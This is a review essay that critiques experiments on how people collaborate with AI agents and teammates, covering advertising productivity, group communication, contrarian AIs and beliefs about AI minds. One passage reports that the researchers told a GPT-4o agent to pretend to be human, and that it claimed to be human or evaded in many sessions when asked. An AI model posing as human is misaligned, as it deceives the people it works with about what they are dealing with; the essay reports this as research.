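The AI partner in Chen and Zhang's writing experiment mostly followed a script. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which the AI chose when to speak and what to write. The 2,234 participants made advertisements in a shared online workspace, some with an AI agent and others with another person.

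### The workspace and the agent

Ju and Aral built the workspace, called Pairit, for experiments of this kind. The screen shows a chat window next to an advertisement with a headline, main text, description and picture. Both partners can edit any part of the advertisement and see each other's changes immediately, as in Google Docs. They can pick one of seven stock pictures or generate a new one with DALL-E 3. Pairit records every message and edit.

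Participants had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for the annual report of a real think tank. They earned $9 each, and making more and better advertisements improved their chances of winning a $100 prize.

The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software gave it the task, the chat so far, the current text and a screenshot of the picture. The agent then chose to wait, send a message, edit the text, select a picture or generate one. It could do everything its partner could except submit an advertisement. Ju and Aral told it to write informally, pretend to be human, consult its partner before every action and "prioritize user engagement over actions".

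Ju and Aral randomly assigned people to work with an AI agent or another person, and nobody learned which kind of partner they had until after the session. The researchers dropped 83 sessions in which one of two human partners didn't finish, which left 1,258 people paired with the agent and 976 paired with another person. This removed 14% of the human-human teams but no human-agent teams, so the split between the two groups is no longer strictly random.

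The teams submitted 11,024 advertisements. About 1,200 other people each rated 40 of them on seven-point scales, judging whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", whether the picture was appealing and how likely they were to click.

### More advertisements per person, fewer per team

| Average number submitted in 40 minutes | Two people | A person and the agent |
|---|---|---|
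| Per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |

People working with the agent submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people working with each other. An earlier version of the paper reported a 60% gain, the figure in Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say*. The calculation counts only the human workers, which makes sense for an employer deciding whether to pair staff with each other or with software. Teams of two people still produced more advertisements in total than teams of one person and an agent.

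Ju and Aral suggest that the agent partly replaced a second person. But no participants worked alone, so they can't show how much of the output was due to the agent. Someone working alone might have made 5.8 advertisements too, or more. The rules also favoured the human-AI teams. Both people in a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person with the agent could submit without its consent, so part of the gain may come from not having to agree with anyone. Ju and Aral acknowledge the lack of a solo group and cite earlier studies in which AI tools made individuals faster, so the agent probably contributed something.

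People working with the agent filled in the headline, main text and description more often than people in human-human teams, by 15 to 17 percentage points, so their lead did not come from submitting incomplete advertisements. Their text was also rated 0.33 points higher. But the ratings partly depended on whether the text was present, so some of that difference may come from completeness rather than better writing.

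Pictures from human-human teams scored 0.13 points higher than those from human-AI teams, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of team's advertisements. Ju and Aral attribute the weaker pictures to the model, which had learned to predict words rather than to judge what people find attractive. They call this pattern of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". Two people may also choose pictures better than one, whatever the AI contributes, and again a comparison group of people working alone would have helped to test this. The model dates from August 2024, so its weakness with pictures may not apply to current agents.

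### Five million views and few clicks

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X. They grouped the advertisements into 400 campaigns of five and gave each campaign its own set of American postcodes, so that campaigns didn't compete for the same audience. X showed the advertisements about 4.9 million times, and people clicked 7,546 times, an average of fewer than four clicks per advertisement.

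The two kinds of team did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes: the share of viewers who clicked, the cost per click, how much of the report people read and how long they spent on it. But with so few clicks, the test could have missed a difference of several per cent in the click rate.

Ju and Aral then tested whether the ratings predicted these outcomes. An advertisement whose text scored one point higher had about 3% to 4% better odds of a click. Its readers also spent longer on the report, but this result was significant only when the researchers averaged the time for each advertisement, not when they analysed each visit separately. Neither text nor picture ratings significantly predicted how much of the report people read.

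According to the paper's abstract, better pictures lowered the cost per click, but its introduction reports that this result was not statistically significant. The effect was significant, at 29 cents per rating point, in an additional analysis that also accounted for how likely raters were to click.

Ju and Aral conclude from the text results that working with the agent raised the click rate by about 1% through better text. The random assignment supports the claim that working with the agent led people to produce better-rated text, but the link between better text and more clicks is a correlation. Nobody ran the same advertisement with good text in some places and bad text in others, so other differences between well-written and badly written advertisements could account for the extra clicks.

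The paper also suggests that performance was similar overall because better text and worse pictures cancelled out. Its estimates don't support this for clicks, since the weaker pictures reduced the human-AI teams' clicks by only about 0.1%. An unexplained difference of about 2%, which could easily be due to chance, offsets the gain from text.

### More talking and less typing

People working with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner. Ju and Aral used a small language model to sort the messages into task-oriented ones, about the content of the advertisements or how to organise the work, and interpersonal ones, which were social or emotional. A typical request to the agent was for a picture of a professional at a desk. In a human-human team, someone apologised for having gone to get coffee, and their partner told them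 to take their time.

Task-oriented messages made up roughly 46% of messages with the agent and 37% with a human partner, a relative increase of 24%. The interpersonal share was roughly 46% with the agent and 56% with a human partner, a relative decrease of 19%. Because people with the agent also sent many more messages overall, they probably sent about a quarter more interpersonal messages than people with a human partner. So the agent didn't free them from small talk, although Ju and Aral describe these teams as bypassing much of the social overhead.

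The agent's instructions could explain much of this. Human-AI teams exchanged nearly four messages a minute, and the people in them sent fewer than one, so the agent must have sent most of the messages. It was instructed to keep its partner talking and to ask before changing anything. A person who is repeatedly asked to approve new headlines will send many short messages about headlines. An agent instructed to work quietly might well have reduced the number of messages.

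Ju and Aral measure delegation as the percentage of the text's characters written by a participant's partner. This averaged 58% when the partner was the agent and 50% in human-human teams, where it has to average 50% because the two partners' shares add up to 100%. They report the difference as 17% more delegation. The measure covers only text, and it attributes any addition of more than ten characters at once to the agent, so a participant's own sentence would count as the agent's if they pasted it in.

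People kept about three quarters of the text the agent contributed, but there was no correct answer to compare that text with, so the figure can't show whether they relied on the agent too much.

They also handed over more work after praising the agent. The agent's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after a person first complimented its work than in the three minutes before. Human partners' share did not rise, and Ju and Aral conclude that praise leads to more delegation specifically with an AI. Their other measure, writing speed, does not support this. After a compliment, agents and human partners sped up by almost the same amount (27 and 26 characters a minute), but the human figure was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

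### Knowing that the partner is an AI

After the session, 94.5% of respondents with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI, while only 57% of people with a human partner recognised that their partner was human. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, a 2025 experiment on group learning, fewer than 30% of participants identified the AI member of their group.

Participants rated the statement "I believe my partner was an AI during the task" from 1 to 7. Ju and Aral counted any score of 4 or more as believing it, even though 4 is the neutral midpoint. This overstates how often participants recognized the agent and understates how often they recognized a human partner.

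In 97 sessions, the person asked about the partner's identity or named an AI system such as ChatGPT. The agent said it was an AI in 37 of them, claimed to be human in 28 and avoided the question in 32. Of the people who heard the claim to be human and later answered whether they had worked with an AI, 96% still thought they had.

Ju and Aral say that recognising the agent amplified its effects. In an analysis of teams with and without the agent, people who correctly recognised it showed a stronger shift towards task-oriented messages and delegated somewhat more. But a direct comparison among people with the agent found no significant differences. The task-oriented share of messages was 56% when people recognised the agent and 54% when they didn't, and the agent's share of the text was 60% when they recognised it and 53% when they didn't. Only 56 people failed to recognise it, too few for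 a reliable comparison.

Even a clear difference would not show that recognising the AI changed how people worked. They reported whether they thought their partner was an AI after working with it for 40 minutes, and a partner that followed instructions may have come to seem like a machine. People who often use chatbots may also be quicker to recognise one and more used to giving it instructions.

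Ju and Aral recommend that future work test this by varying what people are told and keeping everything else the same. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, did this in a game where three players divided 12 points and any two could make a deal. All the players were human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. Those players received opening offers 0.73 points lower and earned about 18% less per round. The gap was similar whether the supposed AI was said to act independently or on behalf of a person.

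Believing that a partner is an AI can therefore change how people treat it, even when its behaviour has nothing to do with AI. But bargaining over money is very different from writing advertisements, and Godazgar and colleagues did not study whether the belief makes people more businesslike or more willing to delegate.

### Task talk and social talk

Ju and Aral found that the same way of communicating was associated with different results depending on the partner. They estimated how each outcome changed with the share of messages of each type. The table converts their estimates to the change associated with a share ten percentage points higher.

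| Outcome | Task talk, two people | Task talk, person and agent | Social talk, two people | Social talk, person and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | −0.42 | +0.05 | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| Text rating | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Picture rating | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |

Ju and Aral attribute the pattern to differences in what human and AI partners need. Two strangers have to build some trust before they can criticise each other's ideas or guess what the other will do next, so time spent on rapport helps them later. An AI doesn't take offence or need encouragement, so thanking it or asking about its day uses time and attention that could have gone into a useful instruction.

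This is plausible, but success could also have led to the social talk. Each time two people finished an advertisement, they had a reason to congratulate each other, so pairs that finished more would have sent more friendly messages. Pairs who couldn't agree on a headline would have sent a lot of messages about headlines and submitted little. In human-human teams, the share of messages that were task-oriented fell from 41% in the first third of the session to 31% in the last, which would fit with people chatting more once they have settled how to do the work. With the agent, a lot of social talk may mean the person has lost interest in the task.

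The analysis can't separate these explanations because people chose how to talk, even though Ju and Aral assigned their partners at random. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, which are poor guides to skill at writing advertisements or willingness to work hard. Economists sometimes get around this problem with an instrument, something random that changes the behaviour in question and affects the outcome only through it. Telling half the teams to stick to the task might have served as one, but the paper doesn't use any. Ju and Aral call these analyses correlational in their limitations section, but write in the abstract that task-oriented communication "produced" higher productivity and quality. Bloomberg Government quotes them as saying that fewer social messages were "creating 60% greater productivity per worker", a causal claim that the experiment did not test.

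Some of the claims are too strong even as correlations. In human-AI teams, the share of a person's messages that were task-oriented had almost no relation to the number of advertisements they submitted. A person who sent only task-oriented messages would be expected to submit about half an advertisement more than one who sent none. The paper's large, statistically significant figure is the difference in this relation between human-AI and human-human teams, and it comes almost entirely from the human-human teams.

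Ju and Aral also say that task-oriented human-AI teams overcame the agent's weakness in working with pictures. To make up the average deficit of 0.13 points, a team would have to raise the task-oriented share of its communication by about 56 percentage points. A team starting from a typical share would have to talk only about the task.

The agent's personality did vary at random. Its instructions gave it a high or low level of each of five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, analyse the same 1,258 human-AI teams and find that extraverted agents led to better text and conscientious ones to worse text. The largest effect of a pairing was a drop in quality of 0.39 standard deviations when a conscientious agent worked with an extraverted person. That is the difference between people with the lowest and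 highest possible extraversion scores. For two people a typical distance apart on the scale, it is about 0.08 standard deviations.

No pairing had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork. In the three pairings that lowered quality most, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more. If that is why quality fell, an agent that simply follows instructions isn't the ideal partner either. Ju and Aral disclose that they founded a company that offers AI personalisation, which gives them a commercial interest in these results.

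### Letting the agent write

Human-AI teams also produced advertisements that were more alike than those of human-human teams. Ju and Aral converted the text of each advertisement into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then measured how far each advertisement was from the average for its kind of team, and those made with the agent were significantly closer. The measure covers only text, and some of the variety among human-human teams may come from advertisements with missing text, but the difference itself results from randomly assigning participants to work with a person or the agent.

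Ju and Aral link the loss of variety to delegation. Among people who worked with the agent, those who let it write more of the text had higher-rated text and less varied advertisements. They also submitted slightly fewer advertisements, so delegation does not explain the gain in productivity. Delegation was not significantly linked to picture ratings. If these associations were causal, having the agent write 58% of the text (the average) instead of none would account for about half of the improvement in text and about half of the loss of variety. The simplest explanation is that the text was better and more uniform because the same model wrote much of it.

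The paper reports that human-AI teams with more task-oriented communication "displayed no diversity collapse", but its estimates show only that communication style was unrelated to variety. Task-oriented teams were about as uniform as other human-AI teams, so they had the same loss of diversity.

Experiments that control how people use an AI give better evidence about delegation. *Large language model in creative work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) also studied advertisements and measured their success by clicks on social media. People used a language model either as a ghostwriter or as a sounding board for their own drafts. Ghostwriting had no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse, apparently because the experts stayed too close to the model's draft. Using the model as a sounding board helped non-experts write more like experts. These results fit poorly with the idea that handing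 over more of the text improves it, although the study used an older model and measured clicks rather than raters' opinions.

Controlled evidence supports Ju and Aral's finding on variety. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked people to write creative metaphors and explain them. When an AI suggested the metaphors, the collection became less varied. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI only helped with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, though the wording of the explanations became more alike. Individual writers got higher ratings when the AI supplied the ideas, so each had a reason to use it in the way that made the collection less varied.

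Giving agents different personalities may not be enough to prevent convergence. The advertising experiment randomly assigned agents traits in 32 possible combinations, yet the advertisements still converged. The trait instructions had changed the agents' language only slightly, and all the agents ran on the same model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) tested a mixture of five language models with different personas on stories and scientific hypotheses, and its results suggest that such a mixture can help keep people's output varied.

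## How an AI member changes the way a small team talks

An AI that joins two or more people can change what they say to each other and whether they feel part of the group. In the advertising experiment, the agent could not affect how people treated one another because each person had only one partner. The experiments on groups mostly involve short sessions among strangers, and few measure whether the group made good decisions.

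### Two students, an AI and a mountain rescue

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students, about 80 undergraduates in all. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat, and received new information partway through. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and posed as a peer called "Clever Lamarr". The management consultant Scott Graffius describes this design and its weaknesses in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026).

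The researchers used Group Communication Analysis, a method that Dowell, Nixon and Graesser introduced in 2019, to study the chats. Software turns each message into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares the message with what the same person and the other members said shortly before. This gives six scores for each member.

| Score | What it measures | Result in teams with an AI |
|---|---|---|
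| Participation | How much a member says, relative to an equal share | Highest for the AI |
| Internal cohesion | How closely members stick to what they said before | Highest for the AI |
| Newness | How much new content a member adds | Lowest for the AI |
| Communication density | How much meaning a member conveys per word | Lowest for the AI |
| Responsivity | How closely a member's messages relate to what others just said | Lower between the students |
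| Social impact | How far others take up what a member said | Lower for the students |

The first four results describe the AI, which talked a lot, repeated itself and added little. Only the last two suggest that the students behaved differently. The scores measure similarity of content, so a student who listens carefully and replies "agreed" can still get a low responsivity score.

In the surveys, students who had worked with the AI reported less belonging and lower status in the group. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so this last result is a correlation. Students who already felt left out may have written less, leaving the AI with a larger share of the chat.

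Graffius notes that the experiment had no strong measure of decision quality. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites single-session studies showing that an AI teammate can change a group's moral decisions. But moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these changes don't necessarily mean the decisions got worse.

The main problem with the comparison is that the teams with an AI had one person fewer. Suppose everyone replies to the latest message from someone else. In a team of three students, every reply goes to a student. If an AI joins two students and sends half the messages, many of their replies go to the AI, even if they are just as willing to listen to each other. The researchers used measures per student to reduce this problem, but each student working with an AI still had only one other human to talk to. Also studying pairs of students without an AI would have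 helped to separate the AI's effect from that of having fewer people.

The small number of teams also limits the results. Students in the same team share a conversation, so an AI that annoys one probably annoys the other, and 80 students don't provide 80 independent observations. If each team counts as one observation, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is more than researchers usually call large. It would miss a medium difference of 0.5 standard deviations about seven times in ten. When such a small experiment finds a significant difference, it tends to overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance. The results from the 33 teams therefore suggest that a talkative AI of this kind may disturb a conversation among strangers, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

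Other research has similar findings. Park and Nixon (2025) and their co-authors had already described a GPT-4 agent that dominated its team but remained socially detached. The research centre RC Trust reports an experiment in which pairs brainstormed and then gained either a human or an AI as a third member. Members of teams joined by an AI felt less connected and less like a unit. That experiment also compared two people and an AI with three people, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from having one fewer person.

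### Five weeks with the same agent

Impressions from an 18-minute chat may not last. In *Out of sync*, Nixon and colleagues followed 17 teams on an undergraduate course through weekly sessions with an agent called Alex Ivy. The analysis covers 48 students. The agent chose when to speak, but the software limited it to roughly 30% of messages so that it would not crowd out the students.

Nine teams had a Cognitive Agent, which asked what-if questions when the group agreed too quickly. The other eight had a Supportive Agent, which invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions that others had ignored. The researchers did not allow the Supportive Agent to propose solutions or judge ideas.

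After each session, students rated how well their team had combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreement. Teams with the Supportive Agent began below the others and ended above them (p = .015). Students' use of positive words in their spoken reflections showed a similar crossover. The Cognitive Agent would therefore have looked better if the experiment had stopped after the first week.

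Students found the Supportive Agent less helpful than the Cognitive Agent in every session, by an average of 1.57 standard deviations (95% interval 0.48 to 2.66). This is unsurprising, because the Supportive Agent could not help with the content of the task. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet students with the Supportive Agent used words such as "teammate" more often in their reflections than students with the Cognitive Agent did. Evidently, people can talk about an AI as a member of the team without finding it useful.

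Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they found either agent, but their ratings were higher in sessions when the agent wrote more. If students treat the amount an agent writes as a sign of helpfulness, a designer who tries to raise these ratings may end up with an agent that takes over the conversation.

Nixon and colleagues offer two explanations for the crossover. The Supportive Agent may have gradually taught teams to include everyone, or the students may have bonded over an agent that irritated them. Teams that found their agent less helpful improved more (r = .64), which fits the second explanation. But teams with the Supportive Agent rated it lower and improved more, so the correlation may just reflect the difference between the two agents.

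Changes to the agents could also have contributed to the result. After the first session, the researchers loosened the rules for both agents and used new software to control when they spoke. The crossover therefore compares the original agents in the first session with revised ones later. The researchers argue that this can't explain the result because they changed both agents in the same way. However, the same change could have improved one agent more than the other, particularly if the Supportive Agent's original rules had left it with little to say.

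With nine teams against eight, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations. The researchers dropped two sessions, one because of a technical fault and one because its task prompt was much longer. They tested the crossover on the same data that had suggested it, and they call their tests robustness checks rather than confirmation. Every team had an agent, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than no agent. The ratings measure how students thought they had worked together, not the quality of their work.

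### An AI that argues against the group

The Cognitive Agent resembles a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the option the group favours. Groups that agree early may never hear the case against their choice. Members may keep quiet to avoid conflict, but an AI has no friendships to lose by objecting. Chiang and colleagues built a devil's advocate from a language model in 2024, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) is about an agent that challenges social influence in group decisions.

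The largest of these group experiments, *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), compared supportive and contrarian AIs. It assigned 905 online participants to groups of three, some with one or two AI members. Each group chatted for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Participants did the task alone before and after the chat.

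Nobody told participants that AIs might be present. They correctly identified AIs 30.8% of the time, but they also labelled 27.6% of the humans as AIs, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The AIs still affected the groups. The table shows differences from all-human groups in standard deviations, and a dash means there was no clear difference.

| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality | Improvement on survival task |
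|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one supportive AI | – | +0.59 | – |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.85 |
| One person, two supportive AIs | – | – | +0.62 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | – | – |

Psychological safety is the feeling that one can speak up, take risks or admit a mistake without being punished. People with a contrarian AI in their group felt less psychologically safe, but they improved more on the survival task than people in all-human groups.

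The contrarian AI may have helped by contributing useful knowledge rather than by arguing, since two supportive AIs also helped. The survival task was adapted from a classic exercise with an expert ranking, which may well have been in the language model's training data. These comparisons also involve only some of the 905 participants. On the survival task, 95 people were in all-human groups, 60 worked with another person and a contrarian AI, and 29 worked with two supportive AIs.

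The scores for discussion quality are also hard to interpret, because they cover the AI's messages as well as the people's. Two raters, who did not know which groups contained an AI, scored the chat transcripts for sharing ideas, engaging with others and making progress. If the AI encouraged everyone and built on their ideas, its group could score higher even if the people in it talked exactly as they would have without it.

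Yan and colleagues had no human contrarians for comparison. Since participants could barely recognise the AIs, a person who behaved the same way might have made them feel just as unsafe. The contrarian AIs also used more negative and moralising language than people did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of an unpleasant tone. The AIs' wording explained little of the fall in psychological safety, but the analysis may have missed what people disliked.

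Hiding the role could make matters worse, because people can take an objection less personally when they know that the member was told to object. The students in *Out of sync* knew that Alex Ivy was an AI, and they found the version that challenged them with questions more helpful than the one that encouraged them. Comparing the two experiments is only suggestive, because they differed in almost everything else.

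Whether a devil's advocate improves decisions also depends on how often the group is already right. Suppose 100 groups each lean towards an answer, and 80 of them are right. If an AI that always argues the other side talks 10% of the right groups out of their answer, it causes eight new mistakes. It must then persuade more than 40% of the 20 wrong groups to improve decisions overall. An AI that objects only when it has evidence against the group's answer could do better, but it would need some way to tell when the group is wrong.

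### The AI's words and the group's attention

An AI can influence a conversation without arguing for anything. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether people repeat an AI's words to each other.

In the first, 97 people answered five customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to be either warm and empathetic or formal. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which version each person had used asked how a customer service team should handle complaints. The researchers counted how many words in each remark had also appeared in that person's chat with the AI. People discussing complaints will use words like "response" and "please" anyway, so the researchers also counted matches with the words shown to someone who had used the other version.

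On average, a remark shared 3.00 words with the person's own chat and 2.79 with the other person's. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical remark of 20 words, but these averages differ by only one word in about five remarks. The effect is small, though unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0185). Some of it may come from ideas rather than wording, since a person who has just sent five sympathetic replies has reason to recommend sympathy to a team.

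In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. At fixed intervals, a "Puzzle Master", introduced as an AI, played a recorded message that was either helpful or unhelpful, in a human or a robotic voice. After a message, teams used the AI's terms for the main parts of the puzzle about six percentage points more often. With helpful messages in a human voice, the increase was 15 points. Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned.

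This happened even though people generally did not trust the AI, and 77% did not see it as part of the team. But the messages were fixed recordings, and a team that hears a hint about the octopus curse has good reason to discuss it. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. They are concerned that an organisation can check an instruction sheet in advance, but can't check everything a language model might write.

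The researchers also counted pronouns as a sign of how united the teams felt. Teams rarely said "we" when the unhelpful AI had a human voice, and seemed most united when it had a robotic one. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to unite against something that is obviously a machine. This resembles the idea that students in *Out of sync* bonded over an irritating agent. However, each version of the Puzzle Master had only five teams, so one or two talkative groups could have produced the pattern.

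### Less talk and a lower score

People had time to talk in these experiments, but *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied teams that had to act together within seconds. Three team members flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One steered left and right, one steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Ten teams consisted of three beginners. In 12 others, two beginners flew with Alice, an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. The researchers introduced Alice as an advanced AI.

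Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than all-human teams, spoke less often and for less time, and pressed their controls more. Over three sessions, people came to trust Alice more and rated it as more helpful. Even so, the all-human teams were significantly ahead in the second and third sessions, but not in the first.

Qin and colleagues suggest that talking less contributed to the lower scores. However, the gap was just as clear in trials where no one was allowed to speak. Talking less may therefore be a sign that people were working together badly, or a separate effect, rather than the main reason they missed rings.

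The experiment also can't show that believing Alice was an AI caused the gap. The researchers tested the all-human teams and the teams with Alice in separate phases. The same experienced person always played Alice, controlled the speed and used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. This expert may have flown faster than the two beginners could steer. To test the effect of the belief, the researchers could have had the same expert fly with every team and told only half the teams that their teammate was an AI.

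### Two AI advisers and one final score

When a team with several AIs does badly, people have to work out which AI to stop following. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six games as the commander of a naval force with five aircraft and two AI advisers. Every minute, DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft should protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many should attack the enemy's. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score did not show which decisions had produced it.

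Players generally did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. The timing of attacks, which OffenseAI handled, mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players often kept the same approach to defence and delayed their attacks instead. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the system.

The researchers inferred from how people played that they blamed OffenseAI. Players had rated their trust in each adviser after every game and said whether its suggestions had been wrong, but the researchers did not analyse those answers. Delaying an attack also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so some players may have correctly seen that their defence was failing and chosen a poor remedy, rather than blaming OffenseAI.

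The statistics are also weak. The published coefficients imply that the main analysis of attack timing covered only 27 pairs of consecutive games. They also suggest that it counted pairs in which players changed nothing, so it did not directly test how often people switched.

The experiment also does not show that delayed feedback or a second adviser caused the mistakes. Every player had two advisers and saw a running score during the game, but got no feedback on individual decisions. Parakh and Feigh recommend that such systems show how much each decision contributed to the result. Giving that information to half the players would test whether it helps them correct the right adviser.

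## What people believe about the AI's mind, and whether they take its advice

Some researchers worry that people who see a mind in an AI may rely too much on its advice (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But seeing thought in an AI may not affect reliance in the same way as seeing feelings in it.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice labelled "ChatGPT"

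*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared these beliefs with what people did. The researchers asked 410 American adults 40 questions about the populations of countries, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw ChatGPT's supposed answer and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

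Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT was conscious. About half the participants gave these ratings before the country questions and the rest afterwards.

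The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, the average was about 22, and 43% of people chose the lowest possible score.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. For each additional ten points in their rating, they gave up their own answer in roughly three or four more of every 100 disagreements. Among people who rated its intelligence equally, those who saw more experience in it took its advice slightly less often.

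People who attributed more consciousness to the AI tended to take its advice slightly less (r = −0.10). In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about 50 times as likely if there was no link as if there was a positive one, but the data were not enough to tell whether there was a small negative link or none.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs of accuracy, but see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. The first explanation is close to common sense, but the second is a guess, because nobody asked participants why they rejected the advice. The results may also depend on the subject. Someone asking for advice about a marriage might care more about whether the adviser can feel anything than someone asking about the population of Colombia.

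The experiment can't show whether attributing intelligence to ChatGPT led to better or worse decisions, because the advice was about as accurate as the participants (62.5% against 62.7%). Following it more or less often therefore made little difference to their scores, as in Bansal's LSAT data. People changed their answers in 58% of disagreements and ended with 63.1% correct.

### Saying one thing and doing another

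People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust in its advice at the end of the study (r = 0.25), but they were no more willing to take it.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) suggests that when people who attribute consciousness to an AI are less willing to follow its advice, this can be read as decreased trust. That reading does not fit Colombatto's data, in which stated trust rose with attributed consciousness.

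People who reported more trust in the AI did, however, tend to take more of its advice. The correlation with taking advice was 0.41 for general trust and 0.58 for trust on the country questions. But a correlation of 0.41 leaves about five sixths of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so a belief could be related to trust but not to reliance. People also answered the trust questions last, after seeing themselves accept or reject the advice, which may have strengthened both correlations.

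Some of the link between how conscious people think ChatGPT is and how much they say they trust it may come from how they use rating scales. A person who gives fairly high scores to almost any question will tend to score ChatGPT high on both, but this habit does not affect which country they pick.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people who say a chatbot is conscious may be expressing different states of mind, and that nobody has yet studied these differences systematically. Colombatto and colleagues used a single question, so a firm belief and a passing impression could have received the same score.

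The study was also correlational, so some other difference between people could explain both their beliefs about ChatGPT's mind and how much of its advice they took. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. To find out whether the belief itself affects how much advice people take, researchers have to change what people believe.

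### Machine, tool or companion

Describing an AI differently can change what people believe about its mind, and people already hear competing descriptions. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found that one of the main public debates about AI is whether it is a passive tool or more like a humanlike coworker or companion.

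In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned such descriptions into three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave advice on writing clear requests. The last presented them as companions that show empathy, and ended by calling them "social and intelligent beings". All three had the same narrator and a similar introduction and conclusion.

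In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 people with limited knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. People who watched the companion video gave an average of 5.00 for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. The averages for emotional capacities were 2.15 and 1.62. The video did not persuade people that language models get tired or hungry. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned.

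People who watched the companion video reported less trust in the output of language models (4.31 out of 7) than people who watched the tool video (4.77), with the other two groups in between. In Colombatto's data, people who saw more of a mind in ChatGPT reported more trust in it. Chen's result suggests that seeing a mind did not cause that trust. But the videos differed in more than their claims about minds, and practical tips on using a language model could raise trust in its output on their own.

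### The same reliance after every video

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question they saw an answer and explanation from Theta, a fictional AI whose answers the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves.

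The companion video again led people to see more of a mind in language models, but it did not noticeably change how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

An exploratory analysis found that people who thought language models had more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, as Colombatto also found. Beliefs about the models' emotional capacities made no detectable difference. But the companion video led people to see the models as more intelligent, so if that belief goes with reliance, one might expect the video to have raised reliance too.

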